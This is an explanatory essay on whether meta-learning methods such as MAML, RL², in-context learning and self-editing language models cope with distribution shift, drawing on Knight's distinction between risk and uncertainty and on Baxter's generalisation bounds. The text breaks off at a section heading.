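# Meta-learning as a response to distribution shift: does learning to learn still assume a frozen world?

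## Distribution shift and the idea of learning to learn

Meta-learning, also called learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning that trains a system on many problems so that it learns new ones quickly. An ordinary image classifier learns only to tell cats from dogs. A meta-learning system practises on cats and dogs, then horses and cows, then many other pairs, and is scored on how well it can tell apart two unfamiliar animals after seeing a few pictures of each. Researchers often propose this ability as a response to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. How well it works depends on the kind of shift.

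### One distribution for training and use

In supervised learning, a system receives examples, each an input x with the correct output y, and fits a rule that predicts y from x. The usual argument for trusting the rule on new examples assumes that all examples, old and new, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, calls this assumption a contract. Drawing coloured balls from an urn and putting each one back satisfies the assumption exactly, while data from hospitals and roads satisfy it only roughly and for a limited time.

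Distribution shift is the breach of that contract: P_train(x, y) ≠ P_test(x, y). One can then split the error in use into two parts:

error in use = error under the training distribution + (error in use − error under the training distribution)

The algebra is trivial, but more training data helps estimate only the first part. The bracket depends on where people use the system, and a rule that is perfect on all its training data may still do anything elsewhere.

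One example is the software that many American hospitals use to watch patients' records and alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared alerts before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Such a large increase changes what the tool is like to use, but we can't tell from these counts how many alerts were wrong, since severe COVID-19 can itself lead to sepsis.

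*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts into three main kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the relation between input and output, P(Y|X), does not (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). In label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. In concept shift, the relation between input and output changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. The pandemic plausibly caused all three at once, as routine patients stayed away, the frequency of sepsis changed, and fever with fast breathing now often pointed to a new virus.

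Only some changes in the world show up as shifts in the data, and it is hard to guess which ones will. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* followed several hospitals over years. Monitoring found no shift when two of them adopted a more sensitive version of a standard blood test for heart damage, but it did find one when another hospital changed only the number of clotting tests it ran. Models also transferred from academic hospitals to community hospitals but failed when moved from community hospitals to academic ones.

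Any method for coping with shift therefore needs some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one. *From Approximation to Emergence* asks that this assumption be testable, plausible or enforced by how people collect the data. Meta-learning also makes such an assumption about tasks.

### Tasks and the two loops

A task is one learning problem with its own source of data. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use a very simple task, predicting the flips of a coin of unknown bias. Each coin is a separate task, with its own probability τ of landing heads. The task distribution, P(τ), describes how likely each bias is. In their experiments, every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

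The system, a neural network, sees the flips one at a time and has to give a probability for each before it lands. Its loss on a flip is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the face that came up, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. Meta-training, the training across many tasks, repeats four steps:

1. Clear the network's memory.
2. Draw a coin from the task distribution.
3. Flip it to produce a sequence, 100 flips long in these experiments.
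4. Adjust the network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers its loss on the sequence.

The network learns at two speeds. Within a single sequence, its memory gathers evidence about the current coin and its predictions change in response. This fast adaptation to one task is the inner loop. The slow adjustment of weights in step four, over many coins, is the outer loop, and it determines how the inner loop works. In the coin example, the inner loop doesn't change the weights, so it is in-context learning, the ability that lets a language model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In other designs, the inner loop changes the weights too.

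The network isn't given a coin's bias, so it can lower its average loss only by inferring the bias from the flips. When biases are evenly spread, the best way to do this is Laplace's rule, which predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. The rule gives 1/2 for a coin that hasn't been flipped and 8/10 for a coin with seven heads in eight flips. If meta-training goes well, the network learns to behave as though it were using this formula, without anyone programming it in.

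The scheme is much the same with pictures. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes a collection of animal photographs with only ten per species, eight of them for training. That is too few to train a standard classifier well for any one pair of species. But finding the animal, tracing its outline and comparing ears and noses are useful skills for every pair, and the outer loop can learn them from all the pairs together. The final test uses whole tasks held out of meta-training. The system receives a few labelled pictures from an unseen pair and adapts before it is scored. The unseen pairs still come from the same task distribution as the practised ones.

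### Early history and what the method promises

The idea is older than deep learning. In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using evolution-like search to improve programs, then to improve the search itself, then to improve whatever improved the search, and so on. In 1991 Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier treated the rule by which a neural network changes its connections as something that could itself be learned. Both projects drew on an analogy with biology, in which evolution shapes a learning procedure over many generations and each animal's brain runs that procedure during its life. Sebastian Thrun and Lorien Pratt collected the scattered work in a 1998 volume, *Learning to Learn*. Their definition is still useful: given a family of tasks, an algorithm learns to learn if its performance on each task improves with experience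 and also with the number of tasks. The present wave of research began in about 2017, when researchers applied the idea to deep networks.

Meta-learning is meant to allow quick learning from little data. Hoppmann and Scholz point to robots that pick up a new skill from a few demonstrations and to medicine, where data on one patient or disease is often sparse. They also mention control systems whose parameters change over time, and space missions whose models must adapt as conditions change. These last two uses involve a larger claim, that meta-learning can handle continuing change as well as learn new tasks from little data.

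### Four degrees of change

"Coping with change" can mean at least four things, and the coins are enough to tell them apart.

1. New data from a known task. The system trained on one particular coin, and somebody flips that coin again.
2. A new task from the same distribution. Somebody draws a fresh coin by the old procedure, and its bias is, say, 0.37, a value that no training coin happened to have.
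3. A task distribution that shifts in a way the designer described. The designer foresees that users will bring only two sorts of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, where training spread the biases evenly.
4. A kind of change nobody described. The sequence no longer comes from a coin with a fixed bias, and no one who built the system considered that it might not.

Ordinary supervised learning covers new data from a known task. Meta-learning's main gain is that it also covers new tasks from a known distribution of tasks. A coin of bias 0.8 is a large distribution shift for a predictor trained only on a coin of bias 0.2, but an ordinary case for a system trained on coins of all biases. Genewein and colleagues state that a bias which never came up in training is not a substantially novel task if the training distribution could have produced it. To be substantially novel in their sense, a task must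 have zero probability under that distribution and also require behaviour unlike anything learned from the training tasks. They concede that this is hard to judge for the largest models, because nobody has an explicit description of the pretraining distribution.

A shift in the task distribution can make predictions worse even when every task is familiar. After two heads in five flips, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 3/7, or about 0.43, on the next flip. But if all coins have a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, in equal numbers, the same flips make the 0.2 coin four times as likely as the other, and the right prediction is 0.32. Training for the two-coin world would fix this, but the designer has to anticipate it.

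Now suppose that a machine lays the coins down alternately, heads then tails. After the first head, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 2/3, although the next coin will be tails. This probability is 3/5 after the second head and 4/7 after the third, and it continues to fall towards 1/2. After each tail it is exactly 1/2. Even after a thousand coins, the rule does no better than guessing. More evidence cannot help, because the rule uses only the totals of heads and tails, and the pattern is in their order.

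However, now that this example has described alternation, a designer could add alternating sources to the training tasks. Which changes belong to the fourth degree therefore depends on the designer and the date, since the degree covers whatever is missing from the designer's finished list. Economists have argued for a century about how to handle these missing changes.

### Risk, uncertainty and Friedman's objection

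Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. One can calculate the probability of each roll of a fair die, but to estimate the chance that a building burns down, one has to count fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works has to rely on judgement, because the decision is so unlike any other that there are no similar cases to count. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He did not think the boundary was sharp, and he granted that the manufacturer still forms an estimate and even a view of how far to trust it.

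Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. We may treat people, he wrote, "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event", a passage that Kay quotes in *Radical Uncertainty* in order to attack it. Friedman's view has a serious argument behind it, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If a person's choices fit no consistent set of probabilities, an opponent can offer them a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. On this argument, sensible people must act on probabilities, whether or not they can state them, so Knight's uncertainty is only risk with personal probabilities. In machine learning, the same objection would eliminate the fourth degree, because a learner with a broad enough prior, meaning its initial probabilities over tasks, would already have assigned a probability to every change.

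Kay replies that rational people turn down most bets, and no bookmaker can profit from someone who says "I don't know" and walks away. That is true of betting shops, but it seems a weak answer for the manufacturer, who cannot walk away because leaving the works as they are is also a choice. Likewise, a sepsis alarm must either sound or stay silent.

A better reply starts from Friedman's word "conceivable". According to Langlois and Cosgel (1993), in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*, Knight worried mainly that decision-makers cannot list the possible outcomes. The missing probabilities were secondary, since one must estimate what might happen before estimating how likely it is. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue instead that Knight accepted personal probabilities and had in mind situations where insurance markets collapse. Langlois and Cosgel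 agree about the probabilities but think the insurance explanation leaves out Knight's main concern. Knight's text supports them, because he defines the third case by the absence of any "valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". If they are right, Knight's uncertainty is about events that nobody has conceived, and it remains even if Friedman can assign a probability to every other event.

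Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this predicament limited awareness and illustrate it with a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to destroy an invasive cactus. She gives a probability of 0.9 to the moth eating the cactus and 0.1 to it not doing so. These probabilities are consistent, but they leave out the possibility that the moth eats the native plants, and checking them for consistency won't reveal the omission. Leonard Savage, who worked with Friedman on the theory of choice under uncertainty, recognized this limit. As *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts, he confined his theory to "small worlds", where one can always look before leaping, and thought it preposterous to treat every world as small. Decision theorists still study the problem. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations*, examines decision trees that grow over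 time in ways no one can model accurately in full detail.

The alternating coins give a precise example of this in a learning system. Laplace's rule assigns a probability to every possible string of heads and tails, so it fully meets Friedman's condition, but it doesn't account for every process that could produce those strings. When the data come from a process it omits, the system still produces probabilities, but they have no sound basis. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) make much the same point about neural networks far from their training data in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*. A change therefore belongs to the fourth degree when neither the task distribution nor any shift the designer described includes it, so that the system's probabilities are no longer well founded.

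Preparation can still be useful. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people can learn to recognise the situations in which surprises are likely, even though they cannot say what the surprise will be. A manufacturer, for example, can keep some cash in reserve without knowing what it will be needed for.

Meta-learning is designed for new tasks from the same distribution, and Jonathan Baxter's theory of it covers that case. Lehman and colleagues object that the method still assumes a frozen world, in which the process that produces the tasks stays the same throughout training and use. Which of the four degrees does meta-learning cover in practice, and does anything in its training reward a system for preparing for the fourth?

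## How a meta-trained system adapts to a new task

A meta-trained system's ability to handle new tasks depends on which parts of it can still change after meta-training. Some systems keep updating their weights by gradient descent, as in ordinary training. Others keep their weights fixed and adapt only through an internal memory. Both work well on tasks like those in training, but they behave very differently when the tasks change.

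### Gradient steps from a learned starting point

Gradient descent lowers a network's loss by moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Ordinary training starts from random weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) keeps gradient descent but uses meta-training to choose the starting weights. The method, MAML, looks for weights from which one or a few gradient steps on a handful of examples give good results on a new task.

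Write θ for the starting weights, L_i for the loss on task i and ∇ for the gradient. The inner loop takes a step of size α on a few examples from the task:

θ′_i = θ − α ∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop then measures the loss of the adapted weights θ′_i on fresh data from the same task, adds up these losses over several tasks, and moves the starting point to lower the total:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ_i L_i(θ′_i)

How well θ itself predicts does not enter the sum. Only performance after adaptation counts.

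The coins make the arithmetic easy. Let the model be a single number θ, its probability of heads, and let the loss be the average squared difference between θ and the flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The gradient is then 2(θ − m), where m is the share of heads. Start at θ = 0.5 with α = 0.25, and draw two coins:

| | Heads in 5 practice flips | θ′ after one step | Share of heads in fresh flips | Gradient for the outer loop |
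|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin A | 4 | 0.65 | 0.8 | −0.15 |
| Coin B | 3 | 0.55 | 0.7 | −0.15 |

For coin A, the inner gradient is 2(0.5 − 0.8) = −0.6, so the step takes θ from 0.5 to 0.65, which is still 0.15 too low for the fresh flips. Raising the starting point raises the adapted value by half as much, so coin A contributes 2 × (−0.15) × ½ = −0.15 to the outer gradient. Coin B contributes the same amount. With β = 0.1, the starting point moves from 0.5 to 0.53, because the coins in this example tend to land heads.

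The factor of ½ comes from taking a gradient through a gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. Finn and colleagues also tried skipping this step, which in the coin example means replacing ½ by 1. On a standard photograph test, where a network must tell five new classes apart after seeing one example of each, accuracy fell only from 48.7% to 48.1%. A network trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned reached 28.9%.

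A starting point with many weights can encode much more than a typical value. Finn and colleagues meta-trained a small network on sine waves whose height and phase differed from task to task. Given a few points from only one half of the input range, the network could still predict the other half of the wave, so it had learned that the waves repeat. A network trained on the same waves without MAML could not do this, because different waves have different outputs for the same input and the network had not learned a good way to choose between them.

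The inner loop can take more than one step. On coin A's practice flips, further steps move θ from 0.65 to 0.725, then 0.7625, and on towards 0.8. They would approach 0.8 from any starting point. In the sine-wave test, the network also kept improving beyond the number of steps used in training.

### Adaptation in memory, with fixed weights

Two papers from November 2016 took the other route in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step, the network receives its last action, the reward and its current observation. The agent plays several episodes in the same maze, and the state carries over between them. The researchers clear the state when they move the agent to a new maze. Training maximises the total reward over all the episodes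 in one maze, so the agent does best by exploring in the first episode and going straight to the target in the next.

Duan and colleagues also tested the method on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. With five machines and ten pulls, the trained network earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a method that is provably optimal for a closely related version of the problem. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same network design matched the Gittins index when they trained it to copy that method's choices, so the shortfall came from the outer loop, which had failed to find an inner loop that the network was able to run.

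Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, froze the agent's weights after training and showed that it still learned within each new problem. One of their tests had eleven slot machines. One paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid at most 1, but the amount revealed which machine paid 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh first, giving up some reward for the information. In another test, the odds changed during play, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The agent relied more on recent results when the odds were changing quickly. It could therefore handle change, although its training episodes had contained both speeds.

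The memory also picks up other regularities in training. Wang and colleagues trained agents on pairs of slot machines whose payout probabilities always summed to one, so a loss on the left machine was good evidence for the right one. The agents learned to use this and did very well on such pairs, but the same training made them do worse on pairs with unrelated probabilities.

Laplace's rule is a simple example of such a learner, with two running counts as its memory. After four heads in five flips, it predicts heads with probability 5/7, or about 0.71, compared with 0.65 after one MAML step. It adapts quickly because it assumes that each coin has a fixed bias, and for the same reason it never learns the pattern of the alternating coins.

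### In-context learning and the limits of a prompt

In-context learning in language models works the same way, since the examples in a prompt change only the model's internal activations. Genewein and colleagues therefore treat it as memory-based meta-learning. Each document in the training text serves as a task, the context serves as the memory, and the model lowers its next-word loss by quickly inferring the type of document. The meta-training is implicit because nobody labels the tasks or chooses their distribution. Ideally, the network becomes the best possible predictor for its training distribution, but Genewein and colleagues grant that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can all make real models deviate from this ideal.

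If a prompt only supplies evidence to a fixed learner, it can only produce predictions that some evidence would produce. Genewein and colleagues tested this on networks meta-trained on coins of every bias. They first looked for prompts that would make a network predict a single coin of bias 0.2 well. Under Laplace's rule, one head and five tails give a prediction of 2/8, or 0.25, and 200 heads in 1,000 flips give almost exactly 0.2. The researchers also tried soft prompts, which are sequences of numerical vectors tuned by gradient descent that need not correspond to real flips. A soft prompt of six vectors gave the best possible predictions, which no sequence of six real flips did.

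No prompt reached the best performance in the two-coin world, where every coin has a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. A good predictor for this world has to allow for both values and rule out everything between them. But a learner that starts from evenly spread biases ends up with a single most likely value after any sequence of flips. Three heads and three tails, for example, point to 0.5, which neither coin has. Soft prompts helped but still fell short, even with 25 vectors. Retraining all the weights did reach the best performance, and so did LoRA, a method that takes less compute and adds small trainable matrices to a Transformer's existing weights.

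Both coins were familiar from training, and the designers knew exactly how the distribution had shifted, but the weights still had to change. Tuning also used 256,000 sample sequences from the target distribution, so the experiment shows how well a model can adapt when someone has plenty of data from the changed world to tune it with. A system that has to adapt without that help is at a large disadvantage.

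Genewein and colleagues argue from theory that a prompt may not be enough for a substantially novel task, since it selects among behaviours the model already has. They cite experiments by Petrov, Torr and Bibi in which tuned prompts brought out existing skills but could not teach new ones. In one of their own experiments, however, a soft prompt made even an untrained Transformer predict coin flips fairly well for about 50 flips, the length used in tuning, before its predictions quickly got worse. Soft prompts can therefore do more than supply evidence, though it is unclear how much more. Changing the weights is more flexible, but it can damage performance on the old tasks unless someone keeps a copy of the original model.

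### Tasks outside the training distribution

MAML cannot invent a new learning rule, but Finn and Levine (2017) proved in *Meta-Learning and Universality* that this hardly limits what it can learn. For a sufficiently deep network, there are starting weights from which a single gradient step approximates any continuous function of the training examples and the new input, provided that the function ignores the order of the examples. The proof covers the usual squared-error and cross-entropy losses. It fails for losses such as absolute error, because the correct answer cannot be recovered from their gradients.

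This result shows what suitable weights could do, but not that meta-training will find them. Because of the condition about order, a MAML model could learn to predict the alternating coins only if each example included the previous flip as an input.

So the practical difference has to come from what each inner loop does by default on an unfamiliar task. Finn and Levine compared MAML with two methods, SNAIL and MetaNet, that learn their adaptation procedure. All three did about equally well on tasks like those in training, but MAML did better on sine waves taller than any in training and on artificially stretched or slanted handwritten characters.

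Researchers call a learning algorithm consistent if, given unlimited data from any task, it ends up with the right answer for that task. MAML usually gets this label because it adapts by gradient descent. RL² does not, since its update rule is a product of training and could do anything with inputs of a new sort. The label is partly a courtesy. As Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out, deep reinforcement learning seldom meets the conditions of the theory. They therefore measured what happens with a large but finite amount of data:

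score = (reward after adapting the meta-trained agent − reward of an untrained agent) / (reward after training from scratch − reward of an untrained agent)

A score of 1 means the agent ended up as good as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means it was no better than an untrained agent. All the test tasks had zero probability in meta-training. In the navigation task, for instance, an agent that had trained on goals in the left quarter of a circle might have to reach one on the right. Other tasks used a simulated cheetah and a simulated ant. Xiong and colleagues also tested VariBAD, a memory-based method with a separate network for inferring the task. They ran both memory-based methods first with fixed weights and then with gradient updates.

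| Method | Navigation | Navigation, reward only near the goal | Cheetah, new speed | Cheetah, from speed to direction | Between cheetah and ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| RL², updated weights | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, updated weights | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

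The memory-based agents mostly failed with fixed weights, and in ordinary navigation they did worse than untrained agents. Updating their weights raised their scores. The scores average only three training runs per setting, but the gains are large.

These rescues were slow, however. Adaptation in navigation took up to two million steps, or 20,000 episodes, and the hardest transfer took up to ten million steps. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, without the quick learning that justifies meta-training. In most of the unfamiliar navigation tasks, the memory-based agents with updated weights took longer to reach their best performance than an agent trained from scratch. On the cheetah, as a rough rule, previous training saved time if the new speed was closer to the practised speed than to standing still. An agent trained to run forwards at a speed of 2.5 would have a head start on 1.5,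 but not on running backwards.

MAML scored 0.00 when reward came only near the goal, because the agent searched only in the direction where it had found goals during training. It never found a reward, so every gradient was zero and the weights did not change. Consistency depends on informative data, which an agent that collects its own data can fail to gather. VariBAD did better because updating its other components disturbed its behaviour enough to make it wander, sometimes in the right direction.

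Adaptation also requires deciding when to start updating the weights. Constant updating is one option, but Xiong and colleagues found that it slightly hurt performance on familiar tasks. They left automatic detection of shift to future work.

### Simple fine-tuning on distant images

*A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (Guo, Codella and colleagues, 2019) challenged meta-learning more directly by comparing it with plain fine-tuning on image classification. The networks were trained on everyday photographs and tested on four collections that look progressively less like them: diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Each test task had five new classes, with 5, 20 or 50 labelled examples of each. For meta-learning, the networks trained on small tasks made from the photographs. For fine-tuning, a network learned to classify the photographs in the ordinary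 way and then continued training on the new examples. All the methods used the same type of network and were scored on the same 600 tasks per setting.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers | 67.2% |
| Ordinary training, then only a new final classifier | 64.2% |
| ProtoNet (meta-learning) | 59.8% |
| MetaOpt (meta-learning) | 57.4% |
| RelationNet (meta-learning) | 54.5% |
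| Random weights, then only a new final classifier | 54.0% |
| MatchingNet (meta-learning) | 50.2% |

Guo and colleagues found that meta-learning methods trailed fine-tuning by an average of 12.8%, though the best of them, ProtoNet, trailed full fine-tuning by only 7.5 points. MatchingNet did worse than a network with random features. MAML's published average of 38.8% is misleadingly low because it ran out of memory with 50 examples per class, and the average counts those missing runs as zeros. On the eight settings MAML completed, it and ProtoNet both averaged 58.1% accuracy, while fine-tuning averaged 64.5%.

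With five examples per class, fine-tuning beat ProtoNet 89% to 80% on crop diseases but only 26% to 24% on chest X-rays. Guessing gives 20% on the X-rays, so neither method had learned much there.

Fine-tuning beat the meta-learners partly because it could change all the network's weights at test time. But an ordinarily trained network also beat every meta-learner when only a new final classifier was trained. Guo and colleagues suggest that the meta-learners were fitted to the distribution of photograph tasks, which improves their results on photographs but worsens them on other tasks. This explanation is consistent with MAML's original tests, where it beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on familiar kinds of photograph.

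Later work narrowed the gap but did not settle which approach adapts better. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) combined MAML with several other techniques and beat the benchmark by 6.51%. Its meta-learned fine-tuning did especially well on images similar to the training photographs, but simple fine-tuning with artificially varied examples still worked better on images that were very different. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation* (2021) made the training tasks harder and found that meta-learning beat fine-tuning when both received the same extra examples at test time. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) reported a similar result.

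Much of the field nevertheless moved to ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning, as *ReFine* (2022) describes. On *Meta-Album* (2023), a newer and more varied collection of images, fine-tuning beat MAML and Matching Networks, but it only narrowly beat ProtoNet on unfamiliar kinds of image with one example per class. Practising on many small tasks does not seem to prepare a network for a large shift on its own. The range of those tasks and the amount of retraining allowed at test time both affect the result.

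### Language models that change their weights in use

Fine-tuning on a new task needs labelled examples, which a deployed system often lacks. Text provides its own labels, because each word can serve as the label for the words before it. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses these labels to keep training a language model while it reads. The model predicts the next word of its context and takes gradient steps on its errors, which compresses what it has read into its weights. As in MAML, meta-learning during training provides initial weights suited to these updates.

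The main aim was to reduce the computation needed for long documents. A standard Transformer uses full attention, which relates each new token (a word or piece of a word) to all the earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the text. With test-time training, that computation stays constant, and at a context of 128,000 tokens the method ran 2.7 times faster than full attention. It also kept its advantage in prediction loss as the context grew. The design makes the two inner loops harder to distinguish, because the weights become the memory and gradient descent updates them. That gives it a better claim to consistency than in-context learning, although low loss on long documents is not evidence that it can cope with a shift in the kind of document.

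*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) puts more of the inner loop under learned control. Its framework, SEAL, gives the model some new material C, for instance a passage of text. The model writes a "self-edit", consisting of its own training examples and sometimes settings for the training run, and then fine-tunes on it:

θ′ ← SFT(θ, self-edit)

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the updated model attempts a task τ linked to the material, such as answering questions about the passage. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing self-edits that raise performance on τ. The inner loop still uses gradient descent, but the outer loop now teaches the model what to train on.

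A successor, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. It could collect new data, change how the model reasons when it is used, or rewrite the software around it. There are so many possible edits that building and evaluating arbitrary ones is difficult. In practice, both projects let the model choose only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights.

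The inner loop is also less clearly consistent when the model writes its own training data. Gradient descent approaches the right answer when its examples come from the task itself. If a model misunderstands an unfamiliar passage and its notes repeat the mistake, gradient descent will fit the mistake, and more steps will fit it more closely.

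## What meta-training optimises and what it guarantees

Experiments on particular networks can't establish what meta-training achieves in general. That requires mathematics, which brings its own assumptions. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how many tasks and examples a learner needs before its results on training tasks reliably predict its results on new ones. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, identified the predictor that meta-training would produce if it worked perfectly. In both cases, we can calculate how much of the guarantee remains when new tasks come from a different distribution.

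### Baxter's model

No learner can generalise from examples alone. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, so a learner has to favour some rules over others before it sees the data. This preference is its inductive bias. Engineers usually supply it by hand, for instance by choosing which features of an image a classifier may use. Baxter proposed learning the bias from related tasks.

In his model, a task is a probability distribution P over inputs and correct outputs, and Q is the task distribution. A hypothesis space H is a set of rules that the learner is willing to consider, such as all the animal classifiers that use only ear shape and nose length. The designer supplies a family of these spaces, perhaps one for every possible set of features, and the learner has to pick a single space that suits the whole environment. The error of a space is

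er_Q(H) = average over tasks P from Q of [ min over rules h in H of er_P(h) ]

where er_P(h) is the expected loss of rule h on task P, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This error is small only if H contains a good rule for most of the tasks that Q produces. A small space has a further advantage, because the learner then has fewer rules to eliminate on each new task and needs fewer examples.

The learner doesn't know Q. It receives n tasks drawn from Q, with m examples of each, and can measure the training error of the best rules in H on those examples. Baxter proved that if n and m are large enough, then with high probability er_Q(H) exceeds this training error by at most a chosen margin ε, for every space in the family at once. The theorem holds for any distribution Q, but it requires new tasks to come from "the same distribution that generated the training tasks".

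When the spaces correspond to sets of features, the number of examples needed per task has the form

a + b/n

Here a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the right features, and b measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. If a is 20 and b is 10,000, then ignoring constant factors, a learner with one task needs 10,020 examples. With 100 tasks it needs 120 per task, and with 10,000 tasks it needs 21 per task, because examples from every task help to find the shared features. For simple yes-or-no features, Baxter also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

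For a margin of 0.1, the theorem requires at least 6,400 tasks with at least 6,400 examples each, but far fewer can be enough in practice. Baxter and Peter Bartlett trained a network on 400 Japanese characters and found that its features worked for about 2,600 others, even though the features had several hundred thousand adjustable weights.

Since er_Q(H) is an average over tasks, it can be low even when the error on some tasks is high. If the average is 0.05, as many as one task in ten could have an error of 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. The share can't be larger, because those tasks alone would push the average above 0.05.

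The designer still has to choose the family of spaces, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias. If none of the spaces contains good rules for most tasks, more training will not help. Baxter (1998), in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, relates this to David Hume's argument that we have no grounds for induction prior to experience. Learning a bias does not answer Hume's argument, because the learner can only choose among the biases the designer has supplied. If no small set of features works in an environment, a learner that searches for small sets will end up with a poor one. Learning the bias does let the designer assume much less, since it is easier to guess that good features exist than to name them.

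### The cost of a different task distribution

Suppose that a system trained on tasks from Q now meets tasks from another distribution, Q′. One standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, TV(Q, Q′), which is the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and Q′ give to the same set of tasks. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If losses lie between 0 and 1, then

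er_Q′(H) ≤ er_Q(H) + TV(Q, Q′)

To see why, suppose the distance is 0.1. Moving a tenth of the probability from some tasks to others then turns Q into Q′. At worst, the loss is 0 on every task that loses probability and 1 on every task that gains it, so the average loss rises by 0.1. The same argument works for the average loss of any trained system.

A system with an error of 0.05 on its training distribution therefore has an error of at most 0.15 on a distribution at a distance of 0.1 from it. If Q and Q′ do not overlap, the bound is 1.05, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1.

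A system can still do well when the bound is useless. Suppose the system trained on coins of every bias then meets only coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8. These two values have zero probability when biases are evenly spread, so the total variation distance is 1. Yet Laplace's rule gets close to either bias after enough flips. Total variation ignores similarity between tasks, so coins of bias 0.2 and 0.2001 count as different tasks. Measures that account for similarity can give better bounds, but they also require assuming that a system's loss changes little between similar tasks.

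Jose, Simeone and Durisi (2020), in *Transfer Meta-Learning*, list the shared task distribution among the key assumptions of standard meta-learning and doubt that it always holds. Their example is a health app trained on one population of users and offered to another with different health profiles. One of their bounds adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sources of data, which can be infinite when one source produces data that the other never would. Their learner may also train partly on data from the new population. This is a shift of the third degree, since the designer already knows something about where the system will be used.

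Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2021), in *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms*, derived bounds for MAML, the method that learns starting weights for gradient descent. With m training tasks and n examples of each, the expected excess loss on a training task that comes up again shrinks in proportion to 1/(mn). An unseen task brings in another term:

|L_new − L_train| ≤ 4αG²·d₁ + (M + 2αG²)·d₂

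L_train is the average loss on the training tasks after one gradient step of size α, and L_new is the loss on the new task after one such step from the same starting weights. G and M are upper limits on the size of the gradients and the losses. Distances between tasks are total variation distances between their data distributions. The average distance from the new task to each training task is d₁, and the distance from the new task to all the training tasks pooled together is d₂.

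Collecting more examples of the old tasks does not change either distance, and adding tasks helps only if they resemble the new one. More examples of the new task do not tighten the bound either. When α is zero, the right-hand side is M·d₂, the bound for a system that does not adapt, so a larger adaptation step can only loosen the bound. Adaptation may still lower both losses a great deal, but in this analysis it does not help keep them close together.

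Fallah and colleagues point out that a designer who knows which training tasks the new one will resemble can lower the bound by giving those tasks more weight. The proof covers only a single gradient step and assumes strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Deep networks do not have such losses. The bound also does not apply to the millions of retraining steps that rescued the agents in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

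### The best predictor for the training tasks

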